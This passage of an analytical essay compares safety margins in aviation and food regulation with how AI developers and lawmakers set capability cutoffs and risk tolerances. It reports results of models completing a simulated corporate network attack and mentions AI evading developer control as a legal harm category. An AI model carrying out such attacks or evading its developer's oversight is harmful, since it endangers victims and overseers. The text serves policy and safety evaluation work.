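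The Air Corps couldn't justify its number either. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, say that nobody could support 1.5 statistically when it was adopted. But the Air Corps had aircraft flying with that margin, and Anthropic had nothing comparable. This was a good reason for Anthropic to distrust the 6 but a weaker reason to have no number at all, since the company could have kept the 6 as a convention and corrected it as evidence came in. Instead, it required a model to be "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which outsiders can't check.

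The fourfold interval lasted longer. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy still called for a full assessment when a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute, as judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it could not measure their effect precisely.

The current version has neither the fourfold interval nor the sixfold buffer. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its example of ordinary progress, effective scale grows ninefold a year, so it would triple in six months. At twice that pace, it would grow ninefold in six months, exceeding the old buffer. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

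## One in a billion flight hours, and a hundredfold margin for food

The factor of 1.5 applies to an airliner's structure. For systems such as flight controls, hydraulics and electrical power, regulators limit the probability of failure. A failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Unlike the factor of 1.5, this limit has a published derivation. Food regulators limit people to a hundredth of the daily dose that seems harmless to animals. This hundredfold margin began as a rule of thumb, and researchers have since replaced parts of it with measurements.

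### From one in a million to one in a billion

The aviation figure goes back to Concorde, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, and decided that Concorde's systems should cause severe accidents no more often than that.

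That limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures can cause, such as the loss of all flight controls. The combined limit was hard to apply because engineers had to calculate the risk from every system before they could tell whether an aircraft met it. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit.

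The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, gave the same derivation in their guidance *System Design and Analysis*, which states that the figure of one hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily".

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | 1 per million flight hours | Accident history |
| Those caused by systems | 1 per 10 million | Rough estimate of a tenth |
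| Limit for all systems in a new aircraft | 1 per 10 million | Judgement that new aircraft should be no worse |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Arbitrary assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 1 per billion | Equal division |

The third step is a value judgement, because it treats the past accident rate as acceptable. The International Federation of Airworthiness offers a comparison that could support this judgement. A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, so one fatal accident per million flight hours is close to one death per long lifetime.

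The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions affects the limit as much as the accident record does. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit of one per billion hours, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, which was the rate from all causes in the 1960s. To keep the original total, regulators would have to lower the limit for each condition to one in ten billion. Anyone who divides a tolerated level of AI risk among several scenarios faces the same problem, because the share for each depends on how many there are.

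The FAA also defines the target in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total. A condition at the limit then has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which fits the definition. But if the aircraft type has 100 conditions at the limit, they would cause about six accidents. Real aircraft should do better, because many conditions are far less likely than the limit allows.

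The FAA first published the figure in *System Design Analysis* (1982), which described its probability ranges as goals that overlap because the estimates are inexact. The FAA is still lenient about the exact value, so an applicant who calculates three catastrophic failures per billion hours can count that as "on the order of" one. It also says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole system of rules have had an acceptable safety record. Engineers kept the factor of 1.5 for much the same reason.

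### Why no test can confirm it

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without seeing it. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many. If the invented fleet flew its 60 million hours with no such failure, its aircraft would be ready for scrap, and testers could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one in 20 million hours.

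Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar point about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If the only evidence that a program is reliable is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Engineers therefore calculate the probability of a catastrophe from failures common enough to measure. Suppose three separate channels can each control the rudder, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, a rate testers can measure within months. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

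This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If a fire or a wiring mistake disables all three once in ten million hours, the real failure rate is about a hundred times the target, however reliable each channel is. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure. They examine each zone of the aircraft for parts that could damage their neighbours, and study events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning.

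The regulators also limit how far a manufacturer can rely on calculated probabilities. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, except in rare cases where engineers can show that it is not a practical possibility. The JAA adds that a long record without a particular failure "can never be enough" to show this.

The FAA works through an example with seven combinations of failures. Their probabilities add up to about 0.9 per billion flight hours, which is within the target, but three of the seven still break the FAA's rules. In one of the three, a fault could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours between checks, so there is a 1 in 250 chance that it is present when a second part fails. The FAA allows at most 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet that limit.

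Regulators do not assign probabilities to some causes of accidents. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in finished software, so it relied on standards for how companies write and check their programs. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the chance of a crew's mistakes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise notes in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that no validated method can reliably predict such mistakes.

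When data are missing, the FAA prefers pessimistic assumptions. For example, it has no accepted figure for how often aircraft meet icing worse than they are certified for, so a manufacturer must assume this always happens unless it can justify a lower probability. For a new kind of system, a manufacturer can start with extra precautions and relax them as service data come in, for instance by allowing more time between checks.

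The target also applies only to conditions that engineers have classified as catastrophic. For major failure conditions, two levels lower, the limit is one in 100,000 hours, and a single failure is allowed to cause them. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down, as major. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly and in time. In two crashes that killed 346 people, bad data from a single sensor activated the software and the pilots could not regain control. A stricter limit for catastrophic failures would not have corrected this misclassification. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document their assumptions about pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance implements that requirement.

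### A hundredth of the harmless dose

To set a limit for a chemical in food, researchers feed groups of animals different daily doses, often for most of their lives, and find the highest dose at which they see no harm. Dividing that dose by 100 gives the amount a person may consume each day. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person.

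The factor came from the Division of Pharmacology at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Retired staff describe its beginnings in the FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980). The agency reorganised the division in 1935, partly to deal with lead and arsenic pesticides on apples. Garth Fitzhugh joined in 1938 and took charge of research on long-term poisoning.

In 1954, Fitzhugh and the division's head, Arnold Lehman, explained the factor in a short article, *100-Fold Margin of Safety*. People might be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and some people more sensitive than others. The test animals were healthy, but some of the people eating the food would be sick. The many chemicals in a diet might also strengthen one another's effects. Lehman and Fitzhugh did not assign a number to each reason. They presented 100 as a good target rather than an absolute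 measure of safety, and saw no scientific way to calculate an exact value. John Frawley, who had worked in the same laboratory and later became chief toxicologist at the chemical company Hercules, liked to call the margin an "ignorance factor".

International expert committees soon adopted the factor to set acceptable daily intakes. Toxicologists later interpreted it as 10 × 10, one ten for differences between animals and people and the other for differences among people. The factor was not originally divided this way, and the division left no separate allowance for chemicals acting together.

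The new structure did make the factor easier to test. Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, used results from about 490 experiments on lethal doses in rats to test the factor of ten for differences within a species. They asked how much a dose that affects the average animal must be reduced to spare one that is three standard deviations more sensitive. About 1 animal in 740 is at least that sensitive. A tenfold reduction was enough in 92% of cases. This supports ten as a reasonable choice, but laboratory rats are more alike than people in age, diet and health, and a lethal dose is a crude measure of harm.

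### Replacing parts of the hundred

The toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each factor of ten into two parts in *Data-Derived Safety Factors for the Evaluation of Food Additives and Environmental Contaminants* (1993). One part covers what the body does to a chemical, such as absorbing it, breaking it down and excreting it, and the other covers how strongly the body responds to the amount that reaches its tissues. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a modified version in 1994.

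| Difference | How the body handles the chemical | How strongly it responds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The 4 has some basis in physiology. Relative to body weight, a rat's heart pumps roughly four times as much blood as a person's, and its liver and kidneys also receive more, so a rat usually clears a chemical faster. The 2.5 is ten divided by four, and 3.16 is the square root of ten. The factors had to multiply to 100, so the split could not show whether 100 was the right total.

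Splitting the factor of 100 into parts did let regulators replace one part at a time. In 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this for boron, which leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Studies had shown that pregnant rats clear boron about 3.3 times as fast as pregnant women, so the agency used 3.3 instead of 4. Data on how much kidney function varies among pregnant women gave a factor of 2 instead of 3.16. Nobody had comparable data on how strongly tissues respond, so the agency kept the default of 3.16 for the difference between rats and humans and another 3.16 for variation among humans. The new overall factor was 3.3 × 3.16 × 2 × 3.16, or about 66, which allows a dose about one and a half times as high as a factor of 100 would.

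Evidence can also show that a default is too low. *Human Variability and Noncancer Risk Assessment* (Renwick and Lazarus, 1998) found that a factor of 3.16 was generally adequate for differences in how people handle chemicals, but not for every group or every way of eliminating a chemical. Since 1996, American law has required an extra factor of ten for pesticides in food to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Regulators therefore use the default until somebody produces evidence for a different margin, so a company that wants a smaller one has a reason to pay for the research.

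The dose that regulators divide by 100 is uncertain too. If a chemical harms one animal in ten, a group of ten animals has a 35% chance of showing no harm, so a small study can make the chemical look safer than a large one would. To avoid this, regulators increasingly fit a curve to the results from all the doses and estimate the dose that would cause a small effect, say in 5% of animals. They then start from the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. A small study has a wider interval and so usually leads to a stricter limit. The EPA used this method for boron.

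The same rule would suit AI uplift trials such as Anthropic's, because a smaller trial would then make it harder to conclude that a model was safe.

### Probabilities or safety factors?

Dividing a dose by 100 does not show how many people would still be harmed. In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson compared the two approaches and concluded that engineers need both.

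Probabilities let people compare risks, decide which to reduce first, and see how much a precaution helps. People can't use safety factors this way, because the same factor can give very different levels of safety. For example, the safety that a factor of 1.5 provides depends on how engineers set the limit load.

But engineers can calculate a probability only for the failures they have thought of, and they may have the wrong model even for those. Doorn and Hansson therefore warn against treating a calculated risk as the actual frequency of failure. They prefer safety factors for hazards whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. A cable with strength to spare may survive a manufacturing flaw or a load that no engineer foresaw.

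Supporters of probabilities can reply that engineers should include the probability that their analysis is wrong. Suppose engineers estimate one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that they missed something and the true rate is one in a million. The average rate is then about 11 in a billion, and ten of those 11 come from the chance of a mistake. Reporting this average is more honest than reporting the original figure alone, but it depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is a guess about the engineers rather than a measurement of the aircraft.

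Safety factors protect against surprises only in the quantity they multiply. Strengthening a wing doesn't protect against a software error. Dividing the dose that is harmless to rats by 100 gives little protection against an effect that rats hardly ever show. For example, thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, seldom causes such defects in rats.

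Aviation regulators already combine the two approaches. The FAA's guidance on probabilities lists safety factors among the basic principles of safe design and reserves them for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". It also exempts emergency exits and emergency lighting from the probability rules, because evacuations can happen in too many ways to calculate their likelihood. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead.

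## Deriving a cutoff from the harm that would be tolerated

British regulators derived aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from an accident rate they were willing to accept. Researchers have tried to derive AI cutoffs the same way, by stating how much harm is tolerable and working back to the test score at which a model would cause more than that. The most detailed public attempt, on cyberattacks, puts a dollar figure on the harm, but its cutoff doesn't follow from that figure.

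### How many deaths, how many dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 sets a limit of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, but applies it only to certain kinds of single incident, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The limit does not cover risks from publicly accessible information or harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

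Lawmakers changed these figures between bills and between drafts. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 referred to "mass casualties", without giving a number, or $500 million of damage. An early version of Senate Bill 53 set the threshold at more than 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later version lowered the casualty figure to more than 50 and kept the dollar figure, according to another Assembly analysis.

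The early version also counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A fraud campaign that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people might have qualified under that wording, but it probably would not now, because no single theft comes near $1 billion.

New York took its figures from California. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered harm to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Her compromise with the bill's sponsor adopted much of the California text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended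 act uses California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Companies and researchers have used other figures. xAI's 2025 framework set its limit at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses 10,000 deaths or $100 billion and calls this "a somewhat arbitrary threshold".

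American agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's recent value is a little over $13 million.

| Definition | People | Damage | Value of that many deaths at $13 million each |
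|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53, early version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act, final versions | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $0.65 billion |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $13 billion per thousand |
| Grading rubric | 10,000 | $100 billion | $130 billion |

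The two halves of the definition roughly agree in most rows, but not in OpenAI's. An attack that destroyed $100 billion of property would equal about 7,700 deaths on this scale but would fall short of "hundreds of billions". The laws also count serious injuries, which have a much lower dollar value than deaths in such valuations, so 50 injuries meet the legal definition at a far lower value than the table shows.

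### A tolerance also needs a probability

None of these definitions sets a maximum probability for the harm. California and New York refer only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, for example a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year that AI leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

Koessler and colleagues would first decide how much harm to tolerate, then use that to set the capability threshold. They wrote in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

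An invented example shows how the derivation could work. Suppose that five groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 5 in 100,000. If a regulator tolerates an extra 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000) because of AI, the total may rise to 15 in 100,000, or 3 in 100,000 for each group. A model may therefore make a group up to three times as likely to succeed. In general,

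highest tolerable uplift = 1 + T / (N × P)

where T is the extra yearly chance of an attack that the regulator tolerates, N is the number of attempts a year, and P is the chance that each succeeds without the model.

Anthropic's cutoff of 2.8 could have come from a calculation like this, but other inputs give very different answers. With 50 groups instead of five, the highest tolerable uplift is 1.2. If there are five groups at first and the model doubles the number who try, it is 1.5.

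The choice of tolerance matters even more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators consider a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss regulators consider even 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. In the example, the stricter British figure allows an uplift of 1.02 and the Swiss one an uplift of 1.00002. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could not distinguish either from no uplift.

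A tolerance must also specify which dangers it covers. US rocket launch regulators used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer that applied the combined limit separately to biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept three times as much total risk.

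A 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths have the same expected harm. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter about large accidents, and lower the probability they tolerate a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. They tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

Regulators in other industries have chosen tolerances by looking at risks people accept in daily life, by copying one another, or by weighing costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, adopted aviation's ratio of deaths to company revenue. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI because it leaves out much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits.

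Even with a tolerance in place, Koessler and colleagues would not base decisions on risk estimates alone. There are few past incidents to learn from, and estimates are least reliable for rare disasters and leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on people who might misuse them. A strict rule would also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies make the overall estimate harder to manipulate by asking separate experts about each step of an attack.

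A company could therefore keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brings large benefits. This is sensible while estimates are so poor, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that setting a tolerance for harm was meant to remove.

### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues, who based their standard for AI research on the pace of progress, used expected harm for cyberattacks. They followed a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. Analysts define scenarios, model the steps in each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results. For each kind of attack,

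expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success.

The derivation starts from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British and American victims with figures for security spending. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

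Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add if anyone could use it. The table shows four of the ten.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm a year without AI | Extra harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
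| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | $0.01 billion |

For ransomware against large companies, the estimate assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. The 60% is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With 5,000 extra attempts and $4 million in harm per successful attack, the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year.

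This total includes only the extra attempts, but criminals who would have attacked anyway could use the model too. If their success rates rose to the same levels in the six most frequent kinds of attack, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

The last step is a multiplier for how the developer releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
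| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers depends on the attacker. Unskilled criminals would rarely pass the checks, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company.

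Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in the California and New York laws. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows. They offer this as a target for auditors and don't claim that any company's vetting achieves it.

The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the laws count damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average loss above $1 billion. In their figures, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year, or one every 380 years. The same model therefore causes 68 times the tolerated harm when losses are totaled over a year, but almost never causes a single billion-dollar incident. The figures also imply about seven such incidents a year without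 AI, which researchers could check against records of past attacks.

### A cutoff of one completed attack

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer add safeguards once a model's rate of completing all 32 steps of the simulated network attack is "distinguishable from zero". Each run has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, and the testers choose the number of runs in advance. The budget is part of the cutoff because models got up to 59% further with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

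The cutoff requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. But the lower end of the interval used, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so in practice a single completed attack meets the cutoff. For example, one success in ten runs gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%.

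The boundary was set at zero because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a cutoff such as 5% would be harder to defend. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six of ten. OpenAI treated its model as having reached the High level for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so Mythos Preview, the more capable model, triggered no requirements under it. A shared cutoff would have applied to both models.

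Anterola and colleagues state that this cutoff does not depend on their dollar figures, and it could hardly have come from them. Even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, the calculation gives $49.9 billion of extra harm a year, nearly all of it from low-skilled crimes such as phishing and fraud. That would be far above a tolerance of $1 billion.

Their numbers do yield a cutoff if the calculation includes only the attacks that the test resembles. For the two kinds of attack on large companies, the added harm is $30 billion a year times the model's success rate. It reaches $1 billion at a success rate of about 3%, or one run in 30. The cutoff rises to about 17% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and falls to about 1.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

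### Which inputs are guesses

The researchers guessed nearly every input except the $500 billion and the test results, and they say so. They chose the attempts, success rates and losses so that the ten kinds of attack would add up to $500 billion. The large share for phishing and fraud is therefore an assumption. The release multipliers have no source either.

The table shows how the $67.9 billion changes with different assumptions. The fifth and sixth rows are calculated from the paper's figures, and the others are the paper's own results.

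| Assumption | Extra harm a year with public access |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' own AI prevents half of the extra low-skilled crime | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' own AI prevents all of it | About $18.25 billion |
| Existing criminals also succeed more often | About $164 billion |
| Attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | About $52 billion |

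The 8.4% comes from a second way of estimating the same success rate. Anterola and colleagues took the chances of completing each step of a ransomware attack from Barrett and colleagues (2025), multiplied them, and got a seventh of the rate in the simulation. They present this gap as an unsolved problem.

Anterola and colleagues are firmest in concluding that public access would cause more than $1 billion in extra harm, and none of these changes alone overturns that. Three of them together would, because the extra harm falls to about $0.55 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion, defenders stop all the extra low-skilled crime, and the success rate is 8.4%. Defenders are unlikely to stop all of it, so the conclusion is fairly safe within the model. The conclusion that access for vetted customers stays below $1 billion is much weaker, because multipliers a little over three times as high would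 push the harm past that level, and nobody has measured the multipliers.

### Why there is no biological number

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars, but declined to give a cutoff. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the death toll. Errors in these estimates may therefore never be corrected, unlike errors in cybercrime estimates, which will eventually conflict with the data.

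They also looked for a test that the best models had not already mastered, that several organisations had checked, and that covered the whole path from planning to release, but they found none. Uplift trials came closest, but only Anthropic was running the kind they wanted, and outsiders could not repeat them.

The researchers describe a method for producing a number instead of proposing one. Experts would estimate how a model affects each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. Safeguards would follow if, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, the chance of success was multiplied by more than a factor fixed beforehand, such as 2. The increase would have to come from stages that need materials or hands-on skill, because they think AI can't help much more with knowledge than it already does.

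That restriction makes sense only for stages that are already close to certain. If a model raised the chance of completing a planning stage from 50% to 100%, it would double the chance of the whole attack, just as a doubling at any other stage would. The ratio is also the same for a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 as for a rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, although the second adds 5,000 times as much expected harm if the death toll is the same. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the absolute increase because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

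### Networks of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues recommend a different tool for cyber risk, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. In their phishing example, the quality of AI writing and the strength of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious message.

In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on phishing messages from an automated AI system, about as many as clicked on messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. If AI writes 10% of all phishing messages, the overall click rate is 0.1 × 54% + 0.9 × 12%, or about 16%. If AI's share rises to 60%, the click rate rises to about 37%. The network also gives the chance that AI wrote a message someone clicked on, which is 33% in the first case and 87% in the second. An analyst who learns of a better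 filter can change that variable and recalculate the rest.

Anterola and colleagues leave links between types of attack out of their model. It adds up phishing and ransomware as if they were separate, although ransomware gangs often get in with stolen passwords, which phishing can supply. They agree that a mature version should include these links.

It also leaves out the part of Murray and colleagues' method in which a computer draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times and reports the spread of the results. The spread can be large. If an attack has six steps and each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the product could typically be off by a factor of about 5.5 if the errors are independent, and by 64 if they are all in the same direction.

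The two methods can be used together. Barrett and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the six-step method, built Bayesian networks to model the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, which shows how much work it takes to produce the inputs.

Jackson and colleagues don't calculate a cutoff. Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and they admit that it keeps some of the faults they criticise in company thresholds. They also report that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Without one, a network can estimate risk but can't determine which test score should trigger safeguards.

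### Objections to the calculation

A figure such as $67.9 billion suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Anterola and colleagues reply that their numbers illustrate a method and should not be used to decide whether a company releases a model. Jackson and colleagues would report ranges of probability instead of single values. A range can be a guess too, but critics can replace a guessed number and see what changes, which they can't do with a word like "significant".

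The estimated number of attackers is harder to defend, because it multiplies everything else and can't be measured by testing a model. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds between 2% and 20% to today's attempts, depending on the kind of attack. They concede that this may be too low if AI agents can work alone, since one person could then launch as many attacks as their computing budget allows. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators may have to make their own risk estimates, which would let them use intelligence that companies lack.

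Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this and suggest that a tolerance may be most appropriate where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company that built on the model could be held responsible.

Jackson and colleagues call choosing the tolerance "a societal, not statistical, challenge". People exposed to AI-enabled crime never agreed to the risk, and public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than developers. They argue that developers already choose an unstated tolerance whenever they release a model.

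This is a good argument about who should choose, but it doesn't narrow the choice much, since British and Swiss limits for the same number of deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. California and New York have so far fixed only the size of the harm. Both leave developers to define the thresholds for judging whether a model could cause it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

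## How an outsider could audit a cutoff

California and New York let developers define their own thresholds, so somebody outside the company has to judge the numbers. An auditor could do much of this without expertise in biology or hacking by asking five questions. Did the developer write down a reason for the cutoff? Did it fix the cutoff before it saw the result? Is the test precise enough to show which side of the cutoff the model is on? Would the developer have acted differently if the number had been higher or lower? Who can change the number, and do they record the change?

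### A written reason

A useful reason for a cutoff explains why it is that number rather than a nearby one. Anthropic's 50% cutoff on software problems has such a reason, because the capability threshold referred to a "majority" of tasks, but its 20% cutoff for removing near-duplicates has none.

The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks from 2025 with the EU's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary rules that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, a justification for them, and a safety margin. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" but gave no details. Meta partly justified its thresholds by tying them to named threat scenarios, but withheld the details of how each could happen. xAI gave numbers without connecting them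 to any particular threat or safeguard.

A cutoff can be good without a written reason, as the aircraft safety factor was. But the auditor can't tell when such a cutoff should change, and has to rely on the other four checks.

### Fixed before the result

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a dangerous model, and the model has a 20% chance of scoring below the cutoff on each. If the developer chooses the deciding test in advance, it will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. If it chooses after seeing the results, it will have at least one reassuring result to cite about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Many medical journals require researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance for the same reason.

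The auditor needs a dated document showing that the cutoff was set before the result was reported. Anthropic's uplift cutoffs of 2.8 and 5 pass this check, because the company published them in an earlier model's system card before it reported the Claude Opus 4 trial. The document should also fix how answers are graded, how many attempts count, and what happens if the model crosses the cutoff. Anthropic had not fixed all of these. Deloitte later changed the uplift rubric while the cutoffs stayed the same, and Anthropic had not specified what further evidence would count against Claude Opus 4.5 once it reached the AI research cutoffs.

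A developer can fix a cutoff in advance while keeping it secret. It can put the document that states the cutoff through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code, and publish only the code. Changing a single digit of the cutoff would produce a different code, so an auditor who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has altered the text. The developer should add random text to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could find a cutoff like 50% by trying every percentage.

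### Which side of the cutoff?

Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard software problems, or 39.5%, and Anthropic treated this as below its cutoff of 50%. A different set of 42 problems would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error,

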